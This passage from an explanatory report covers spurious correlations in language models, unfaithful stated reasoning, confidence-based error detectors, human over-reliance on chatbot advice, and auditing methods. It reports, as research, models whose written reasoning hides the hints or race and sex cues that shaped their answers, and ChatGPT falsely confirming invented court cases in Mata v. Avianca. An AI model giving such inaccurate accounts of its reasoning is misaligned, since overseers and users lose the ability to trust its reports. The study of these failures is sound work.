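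CLADDER, a program published in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions from a described causal structure and a set of probabilities. Recent reasoning models regularly score over 90% on these questions. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that a model can score this high without causal reasoning. Many questions about the effect of an action contain up to seven probabilities, but comparing the first two nearly always gives the answer. A random forest, a much simpler kind of program, scored 87% using surface features of the text.

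Clarke and colleagues then deleted information needed to answer the questions. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy when the background conditions and causal structure were missing. Nobody could calculate the answer without some or all of the probabilities, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when these were removed. CLADDER's questions have been public for three years, so later models may well have trained on them.

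On CounterBench, a newer test with similar questions, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would score 50%. These scores do not prove that the models cannot reason about causes. The random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the newer test must have surface patterns too. Scores this close to chance are also strange for strong models, and the wording of the questions or the settings may have contributed. The formal tests therefore do not show whether a chatbot would recognise the common cause in the manager's figures. Okumura's follow-up question is better evidence that current models often can when asked.

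### Reasons that leave out the cue

If the manager asks why the chatbot recommends the tool, its explanation may omit what actually influenced the recommendation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Planted cues like this one lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer the cue had favoured, and only one mentioned the cue.

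Reasoning models write out much longer working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this working discloses what influenced the answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, so someone reading the reasoning would usually not have learned that the hint had affected the answer. Both models now have successors, which may disclose more or less.

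Models can also leave factors that influenced their answers out of their reasoning when no hint has been planted. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, models favoured some candidates based on race and sex, but their written reasoning showed no sign of it.

One likely cause of inaccurate explanations is that a model learns to explain from explanations people have written. Doctors who advise rest for a headache write that most headaches pass, and hardly any write that they advised rest because the patient apologised. A model trained on their words will give the medical reason whether or not an apology affected its advice. Training can also teach a model to skip the reasoning, as happened in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* when a problem contained a hint.

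### What stated reasoning can still reveal

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, replied to such findings in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argued that the hints in Anthropic's experiment were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough that a model had to work out what they meant, the model almost always showed its working in its written reasoning.

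Other experiments support the view that the written steps affect the answer. Asking for the steps reduced the false reports of drug use that Sakib and colleagues counted and some of the illusions that Mai and colleagues measured.

Stated reasoning can therefore expose many ordinary mistakes. If a chatbot tells the woman with the headache that her pain came on gradually, she can see that it has misread her message. If it advises the manager to buy the tool because users finish on time more often, he can see that it has treated a correlation as a cause.

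But most of the spurious correlations in these experiments resemble Anthropic's simple hints more than METR's complicated ones. An apology can make "seek" less likely and "rest" more likely without any intermediate step that the model would need to write down. So although a mistake in the reasoning is good evidence against the advice, the absence of a visible mistake is only weak evidence that nothing irrelevant affected the advice.

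### Confidence that comes from the wrong pattern

Users tend to trust confident answers, and several kinds of software use a chatbot's confidence to detect false ones. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how well these detectors work when a model has learned a misleading correlation.

The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes, and linked surnames to attributes. The strength of the link was set by ρ, the probability that a person received the attribute that went with their surname rather than one drawn at random from all the possibilities. The researchers trained small models on texts about 10,000 of these people. They then changed the middle names of some of them to create people who did not exist, and asked the models where these people were born, so any city a model gave was a fabrication.

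If there are *m* cities, the share of people with a given surname who were born in the linked city is

ρ + (1 − ρ) / *m*.

Suppose there are 100 cities. When ρ is 0, the share is 1%. A model that has learned the frequencies well would spread its probability over all the cities when asked about a stranger, so a detector that flags answers with a probability below 50% would catch the guess. When ρ is 0.9, the share is 90.1%. The model would give the linked city a probability of about 90%, and the detector would miss the guess. That 90% would be a fair estimate for a real stranger from the same population, but it is no evidence that the model knows anything about this particular person.

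Two of the detectors measured the probability the model assigned to its own words and how widely it spread its probabilities. Another, a linear probe, was trained to separate true answers from fabricated ones using a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model. All the methods did worse as ρ rose, and most failed when it reached 0.9. The probe can succeed only if the model's internal state differs between recalling a fact and guessing from a surname. A strong link probably makes the two states more alike, since both lead to one definite city. The results were similar when the researchers taught the invented facts to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

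Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models to answer "I don't know" to questions about strangers. The stronger the surname link, the less often the models refused, and the less accurately they answered questions about people they had been trained on. Larger models, up to about a billion parameters, did no better.

The paper supports these results with a proof about a simplified learning problem. Every input has a label of +1 or −1. In the correlated region, one label has a probability of 99%, so the average label has a size of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. In the noisy region, both labels are equally likely and the average is 0. Let the size of the model's output, |*f*(*x*)|, be its confidence. Given enough data, a model that fits all its training examples and also predicts new cases well will have, on new inputs,

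|*f*(*x*)| ≈ 0.98 in the correlated region and |*f*(*x*)| ≈ 0 in the noisy region.

A detector that flags outputs whose confidence is below a fixed threshold will therefore miss the errors in the correlated region if that threshold is under 0.98. A model that only memorised its examples would be easy to check, because it would be confident only about those examples, but it could not answer new questions. The proof covers kernel regression, a classical statistical method, and extends only to idealised, extremely wide neural networks.

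Nobody can set ρ for existing chatbots, so the researchers used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how often the subjects of the question and of the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model's answer was the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By the paper's measure, the phrase "computer scientist" overlaps with the wrong answer about eight times as much as with the right one.

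As the overlap increased, models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more consistently. Some of this confidence will have been justified, because things that often appear together are often truly connected, so the increase alone does not show a fault. The results for two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model, are stronger evidence of one. On the questions with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance at telling those models' wrong answers from their right ones. The researchers could not test GPT-5 this way because outsiders cannot access its internal calculations.

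### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question exposes some guesses. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which showed that the answers were guesses. In the example with 100 cities and no link between surname and city, two answers about a stranger would agree only about 1% of the time.

With a link of 0.9, each answer has about a 90% chance of naming the linked city. If a user asks ten times, there is a 99.8% chance that at least six answers will name that city. Repetition evens out the random choice of tokens, but it doesn't correct the error in the probabilities behind every answer. For the same reason, if the clinic reran its drug-use model on the 432 patients the model had wrongly labelled, it would get the same 432 wrong labels.

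Clarke and colleagues ran each of several CLADDER questions 100 times on GPT-5.2. It answered one of them correctly every time, and another, almost identical except for the names of the variables, correctly only 8% of the time. A user who repeated the second question would nearly always have seen the wrong answer confirmed. Repeating the first question would not have revealed that its correct answers depended on the wording, but a counterfactual test, which changes the question, did. When the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working" in that question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong.

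<!-- Note for the editor: none of the pages supplied for this section covers stated reasoning. The accounts of Turpin et al. (2023), Chen et al. (2025), METR (2025) and the written-reasoning result of Karvonen and Marks are from memory and should be checked against the papers. No 2026 measurement of how often models disclose a cue was supplied, so none is given. -->

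## How readily people follow wrong advice

A chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if somebody acts on it. If the woman with the headache reads that she can wait until morning but goes to hospital anyway, the bad advice has done her very little harm.

Following advice without checking it is often reasonable. Reliance is justified when a person has good reason to expect the advice to be better than their own judgement, for example because the chatbot has usually been right about similar questions. Justified reliance still leads to some mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. The woman would show automation bias if she had a leaflet that listed a sudden headache with a stiff neck as an emergency but went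 to bed because the chatbot told her to. Uncritical use means acting on an output without any check that could have shown it to be wrong, as she would if she went to bed without looking for a leaflet.

Most experiments record only whether people followed wrong advice, so it is often unclear whether a participant ignored contrary evidence, did not check the advice, or had a good reason to trust the chatbot.

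### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven short reasoning problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. About two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. On each problem, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

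Participants who had a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Including the problems where they didn't consult it, they solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8%.

The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because most of the people who followed its wrong advice would probably have given a wrong answer without it, often the tempting one. Participants followed wrong advice on about 42% of the problems where the chatbot was set to be wrong, but their accuracy on those problems was only 14 points lower than that of people without a chatbot.

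Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence rating to 77%, compared with 65% without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who reported more trust in AI followed wrong advice more often, and those who did better on a short intelligence test followed it less often.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an answer without critically evaluating it. They distinguish it from offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, and from automation bias, which they regard as narrower. But they identified surrender by whether people followed a wrong answer, which doesn't show what those people were thinking. Someone might work through the bat-and-ball problem, get 10 cents and then find that the chatbot agrees. This would count as surrender even though the person reached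 the wrong answer independently.

People may also find a wrong answer more convincing than the right one. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people could answer. When the model gave no explanation or sources, participants agreed with its wrong answers 78.2% of the time and its right answers 67.2% of the time. They were also more confident after wrong answers and spent less time on them. The researchers attribute this to their choice of questions and don't expect it to hold in general. Still, people who ask a chatbot a question because they find it hard may also find it hard to judge the reply.

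### Rewards and feedback

In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without rewards or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of the chatbot.

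The table shows the share of problems each group solved. For the first column, each person attempted one problem without access to the chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be correct | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback helped people in every condition, including the one without a chatbot, but did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice. Whether or not they received rewards and feedback, people solved a little over a quarter fewer problems with a wrong chatbot than with none. Rewarded participants rejected more bad advice, but they also had more correct answers to lose because they did better without a chatbot.

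Outside the laboratory, people seldom get feedback this quickly. A patient who stays at home and recovers never learns whether the advice was sound, and an employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave counted only right and wrong answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also let people decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The chatbot used a small model, Step 3.5 Flash, and they chose questions it nearly always got wrong.

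In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the chatbot. In a repetition, the figures were 44% and 3%. Accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it across the conditions in which researchers scored accuracy and no money was at stake. Average confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. People with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have guessed.

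In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. Answering therefore gains money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the first of these experiments, participants without AI were right on 33% of the questions and wrong on about 46%, so they lost about 8 cents on average over six questions. Participants with AI were right on 17% and wrong on about 81%, and lost about 38 cents on average.

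Even so, the money had some effect. In that experiment, participants who could lose money consulted the chatbot on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the time, up from 2%, but people without AI declined 41%. The results were similar when the software displayed the advice automatically, as many search engines now do.

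Whether it is sensible to delegate to a chatbot depends on what a person knows at the time. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, the participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions this model gets wrong, and a person who has found chatbots good at trivia has some reason to believe one about a film. The behaviour of participants who remembered the film is more troubling, because they had evidence against the advice and some evidently followed it anyway.

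The fall to 9.2% does not measure how chatbots affect accuracy in ordinary use. The researchers also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models were often right on five of the questions, but all three failed on the one about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Capraro discussed it with IBM Think, the company's news site.

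### Doctors with faulty suggestions

Professionals usually have more evidence of their own to check a chatbot's advice against. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions as well as ordinary medical sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

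Three reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those given some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. These averages include three cases where both groups had the same suggestions. If the groups did equally well on those, the faulty suggestions lowered scores on the other cases by about twice as much, between 23 and 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been even larger.

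All the physicians in the trial used a chatbot, so the results show that they did worse with faulty advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better alone. Faulty advice still misled them after the course, and because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show how much the course helped.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians suggestions from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors inserted in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw how accurate the model was likely to be on each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the suggestions. A suitable warning could therefore have prevented some of the mistakes.

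Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Although the suggestions did not come from a chatbot, the experiment shows automation bias more clearly than the film questions do, because the radiologists had the evidence against the advice in front of them in the image.

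Results from a real clinic are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations where the patient had used a chatbot called PreA with notes from consultations without it. A program trained to tell the two apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no reliable differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. But the notes could also look alike because the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed. The researchers did not plant any wrong assessments, so the comparison does not show what the physicians would do with one.

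### Biased hiring recommendations

Most companies that use AI to screen applicants have a person review its recommendations before rejecting anyone. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reviewers correct racial bias. The 528 participants were US adults recruited online, not professional recruiters, but previous hiring experience made no clear difference to the results.

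For each job, a participant saw five candidates and chose three to interview. Two were White men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves to control the bias. In the moderate condition, the recommendations favoured one group about as strongly as real models had in an earlier test. In the severe condition, they included only one group.

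Participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants favoured the same group as the software, whether the bias matched common stereotypes about the job or contradicted them. The recommendations therefore did more than encourage prejudices that people already held. When the bias was severe, participants followed the recommendations about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

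Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. People who followed the software therefore usually interviewed both men from the favoured group and one from the other group, rather than excluding that group altogether.

Following the software also didn't require anyone to pick a worse candidate, because the four were equally good. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would accept a plainly wrong recommendation. But reviewers are likely to face a similar situation with a biased screening model, where each decision looks defensible by itself and the bias appears only over many decisions. A recruiter can confirm that a recommended candidate is able to do the job, but that won't reveal why the software recommended him over someone just as good.

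### How average benefit can hide harm

Since people follow both good and bad advice most of the time, their accuracy comes to depend largely on the chatbot's. Let *a* be a person's accuracy alone, *e* the share of cases where the chatbot is wrong, *c* the probability that the person follows correct advice, and *w* the probability that they follow wrong advice. Assume that the person always consults the chatbot and that people who reject its advice do as well as they would alone. Their accuracy is then

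(1 − *e*)(*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*) + *e*(1 − *w*)*a*.

Take *c* = 0.927 and *w* = 0.798 from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, and suppose that people alone are right 60% of the time:

- When the chatbot is right, the person is right with probability 0.927 + 0.073 × 0.6 = 97.1%.
- When the chatbot is wrong, the person is right with probability 0.202 × 0.6 = 12.1%.

If the chatbot is wrong in 10% of cases, accuracy is 0.9 × 97.1% + 0.1 × 12.1%, or about 89%, a large improvement on the 60% without a chatbot. If it is wrong in half of the cases, accuracy is about 55%, worse than without one. The break-even error rate is about 44%.

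Both error rates can belong to the same chatbot. Suppose it advises 1,000 people and relies on a shortcut that fails for 100 of them:

| | People | Chatbot wrong | Right without chatbot | Right with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut fails | 100 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 50 | 540 | 831 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 600 | 886 |

A company that measured only the overall result would correctly conclude that the chatbot helps people on average, but it would miss the group that would be better off without it. The harm is greater if the shortcut almost always fails. In the smoking example, the clinic's model was wrong about 432 of 450 patients. A nurse who could judge 60% of those patients correctly on her own would judge only about 16% correctly if she followed the model as readily as Shaw and Nave's participants followed their chatbot.

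These results depend on the assumptions, and people who reject advice may differ from everyone else. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people who rejected a wrong answer then gave the right one about 74% of the time, probably because many had solved the problem before rejecting it. Using 74% instead of 60% for people who reject wrong advice raises accuracy in the subgroup from 55% to 56%. On specialised questions, rejecting advice may help less. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, participants who changed the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

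The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiment was wrong half the time, so people might also follow a chatbot more readily if it is right nine times out of ten. If they followed wrong advice as often as correct advice, accuracy in the subgroup would fall to about 51%. The gain and the loss would both be smaller for people who consult the chatbot on only some questions.

### Invented cases in a New York court

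The court records in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal lawsuit in New York, document in detail how lawyers came to rely on a chatbot's false answers. A passenger sued the airline over an injury from a serving cart, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. In early 2023, one of his lawyers used ChatGPT to look for decisions that would support extending the deadline. The lawyers' brief cited several court decisions that did not exist.

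The model made up the decisions, complete with names, judges and quotations. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, he got the answer that it was and that the others were in well-known legal databases. In this case, as in many others, asking the same chatbot again was a poor way to check its answer.

The lawyer's prompts made the problem somewhat worse. He asked ChatGPT to argue his client's side and then to supply supporting cases, which presupposed that such cases existed. A neutral question, such as whether any court had ruled on the point, would have made it easier for ChatGPT to answer "no". But lawyers ask for supporting cases every day, and a competent assistant who found none would have told him so.

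The chatbot's false answer ended up in a court filing through the lawyers' own errors. The lawyer who did the research could not find one of the decisions and assumed that it was unpublished or under appeal. This was automation bias, since he had evidence against the chatbot's answer and explained it away. A colleague signed the brief without reading any of the cases, which was uncritical use. The airline's lawyers then wrote that they could not find the decisions either, and the judge ordered copies. In response, the two lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had produced. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

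It is unclear from the records whether a spurious correlation led ChatGPT to invent the cases, but they do show that several people could have checked the false answer and did not catch it. The lawyers on the other side, who had no reason to trust the citations, discovered the problem when they tried to look them up.

<!-- Note for the editor: none of the pages supplied covers the US humanities grants case, so this section does not use it. Mata v. Avianca (S.D.N.Y. 2023) takes its place; that account is from memory and should be checked against the court's opinion of 22 June 2023 and the hearing record. -->

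## Finding and reducing spurious correlations

People who read a chatbot's advice one case at a time often miss its errors. A counterfactual audit looks for errors across many cases by making the same irrelevant change to each.

### A counterfactual audit, step by step

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to sort patients' messages into those that need care today and those that can wait. To find out whether an apology affects the sorting, its auditors could proceed as follows:

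1. Choose a detail that should not matter, here the phrase "sorry to bother you".
2. Write matched pairs of messages that differ only in that phrase, covering serious and minor complaints and different kinds of patients.
3. Ask doctors to judge the messages, with no doctor seeing both versions of one. Drop any pair for which the right answer differs.
4. Write a third version of each message with a harmless change of about the same length, such as "I'm typing on my phone".
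5. Run every version five times in new conversations and take the majority answer. Then repeat the runs to see how often the majority changes by itself.
6. Count the changed answers in each direction, and the errors in each group of patients.

Suppose 200 pairs remain after the third step, and in 80 of them the patient needs care today. The table gives invented results.

| Patients | Pairs | Answers changed by the apology | Urgent cases missed: without → with | Unnecessary urgent advice: without → with |
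|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 150 | 15 | 4 → 7 of 60 | 15 → 13 of 90 |
| Limited English | 50 | 9 | 2 → 8 of 20 | 5 → 4 of 30 |
| All | 200 | 24 | 6 → 15 of 80 | 20 → 17 of 120 |

The apology changed 24 answers, 18 towards waiting and 6 towards care today. Repeating the same messages changed 4 answers, and the harmless rewording changed 14, seven in each direction. The apology changed ten more answers than the rewording, which could be due to chance, but the direction of the changes is more informative. If the apology were equally likely to change an answer in either direction, 24 changes would split this unevenly only about 2% of the time.

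Overall accuracy fell only from 87% to 84%, but the chatbot missed more than twice as many urgent cases. Most of the extra misses were among patients with limited English. The test included only 20 urgent cases from that group, so the auditors should test more before drawing a firm conclusion.

Even if none of the 200 answers had changed, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 75 of the clinic's 5,000 messages.

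### Separating a detail from its wording

Many audits don't test a harmless rewording for comparison, which can make their results misleading. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed nearly as many (14.1%). Without that comparison, the gender swap result would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

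The researchers also reanalysed the gender and tone experiments in *MedPerturb* with two Llama models. The edits had a larger effect than a paraphrase of similar length in only 5 of 120 statistical tests, all involving colourful language and the smaller model. Repeating the original prompt was not a sufficient control. The edits had more effect than random variation between runs in 14 of 24 comparisons, but 12 of those effects were no longer reliable when the researchers compared the edits with paraphrases.

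These results weaken the case that the models responded specifically to gender, but they don't show that gender had no effect. The reanalysis used only 100 cases, and some paraphrases may have changed the medical meaning. Patients have good reason to distrust advice that changes with either gender or paraphrasing. The cause matters more to developers, because removing gender from the prompts won't fix a model that reacts to any change of wording.

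*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 352 records from a children's emergency department. Each model chose one of five urgency levels for each record, first from the record alone and then with one line added about a detail such as the family's language, insurance or housing. The researchers also ran the unchanged records five times. One small medical model gave the same answer all five times for fewer than 4% of the records, so they excluded it from the rest of the audit.

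This audit had no paraphrase control, but its results for language partly make up for that. When the researchers added a line saying that the family spoke English, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters changed 19% of its answers. A line about needing an interpreter changed 26%. Much of the 26% may therefore come from adding any line at all. However, the model raised the urgency in 17% of cases with the interpreter line, compared with 5% with the English line.

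Other added lines, such as a note that the patient arrived by ambulance, may be medically relevant, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. An audit therefore needs experts to confirm that the added line doesn't change the right answer.

Auditors must also decide how large a change must be to matter. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models' behaviour, counts an edit as having an effect if it changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. That threshold would be far too high for triage, where a shift of two percentage points could affect many patients.

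### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has listed

A counterfactual audit covers only the details that somebody thought to change. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for text classifiers, which are models that sort texts into fixed categories. Their software works in four stages:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the hypothesis. For each pattern it writes a short program that can check any text for it.
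2. The software keeps the patterns that are correlated with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It examines texts where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. It keeps the patterns that seem to draw the classifier towards the wrong label.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the right label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls reliably, by more than a small threshold, the software counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

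Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on natural language inference with BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019. Ten patterns passed the second stage, and the edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One of the ten paired a premise containing "always" or "every" with a hypothesis containing "never" or "no". This pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten in the training data, but neither classifier relied on it, so a correlation in the training data is not enough to show that a model uses it.

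In film reviews and similar texts, the software found words that were strongly correlated with praise or criticism. It could test 13 of them by editing the text, and none was a shortcut. The classifier's prediction hardly changed when an edit removed the word but kept the opinion. This fits Eisenstein's view that a word like "amazing" can be correlated with praise without being a harmful cue.

The researchers then used the confirmed patterns to retrain the classifiers. BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test of word-overlap rules, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by no more than 1.2 points. They also measured how well BERT recognised toxic and harmless online comments that mentioned various groups of people. A different retraining method raised accuracy in the category where it did worst from 59.0% to 71.8%, but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%.

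UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can check. It could search for the word "sorry", but it would miss an apologetic tone expressed in many ways. The researchers note that it cannot detect shortcuts based on topic or style. Its edits sometimes remove several patterns at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each. The full method also requires the model's probabilities and its training data, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial chatbot.

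### Changing the training examples

Once developers have found a shortcut, they can give the exceptions to it more weight in training. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller compared several ways of doing this in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025). On a collection of abusive and harmless posts, ordinary training gave BERT an average accuracy of 81.3%, but only 35.6% on the exceptions. An established method that concentrates on the group with the worst results raised accuracy on the exceptions to 57.3% but lowered the average to 76.2%.

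Their own method, InterpoLL, blends the model's internal representation of a typical example with that of an exception that has the same label. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two representations, the model trains on

(1 − λ)*z*₁ + λ*z*₂,

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. This weakens the misleading feature in typical examples. Accuracy was 61.2% on the exceptions and 78.8% on average, a better result on both measures, though the average was still lower than with ordinary training.

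More relevant data can also help. Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on about 117,000 case descriptions with urgency levels that nurses had assigned. The share of answers that changed when the researchers added an irrelevant or contextual line fell from 16.0% to 5.3%. The model still raised the urgency every time they added that the child was having a seizure, so it had not simply become unresponsive. But stable answers can still be unfair. If the nurses rated some groups of children as less urgent than they should have, the model may have learned to do the same.

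The trade-off is clearest in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, in which Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. They collected 124 real questions on which a spurious correlation had apparently misled GPT-4o. For example, a model might say it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is shining. For each question they generated ten more images with the same misleading feature. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model on some of the correlations and tested it on others.

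| Training examples | Accuracy on misleading questions | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| real misleading questions | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| generated counterexamples | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| generated counterexamples and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The model improved on correlations it had not trained on, so it had learned something more general than a list of exceptions. But training only on counterexamples lowered its score on ordinary questions by 14 points. The researchers suggest that some of a model's usual performance depends on shortcuts. Alternatively, the model may have learned to avoid the obvious answer because it was wrong in nearly every training example.

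Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how common misleading questions are. The 43.2-point gain outweighs the 14-point loss only if more than about 24% of questions are misleading. Below that, the fine-tuned model makes more mistakes overall, though a developer might accept this if the mistakes it prevents are much more serious. The figures for real misleading questions are imprecise because each test included only about 25 of them.

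Another approach is to remove the words that carry the misleading associations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) proposes using GPT-4o-mini to replace the events in a reasoning problem with random letters, so "Husbands set the alarm" might become "K = 1". A second model then learns to solve the problem from its structure alone. After training on only 100 examples, models with about 3 billion parameters outperformed larger models on CLADDER's causal questions and on a test of logical deduction.

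Replacing the names of events with letters works for problems where the names don't matter. It would not work for diagnosing a headache, because replacing "stiff neck" with a letter would remove the evidence. The CLADDER results also warrant caution, because Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two probabilities in a question often gives the right answer, and this shortcut still works when letters replace the words.

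### Editing features inside the model

Developers can also try to remove a cue from a model's internal calculations. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a common test of such edits, in which a classifier learns to predict people's professions from data where profession and gender are correlated. Researchers set the internal features that represent gender to zero and measure accuracy on a balanced set of people.

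In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, neutralising the patterns associated with race and gender reduced the bias to below 2.5% and had little effect on the models' general performance. Other deletions have reduced performance more. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions for confirmed shortcuts from BERT, its accuracy on ordinary inference questions fell by about 15 points.

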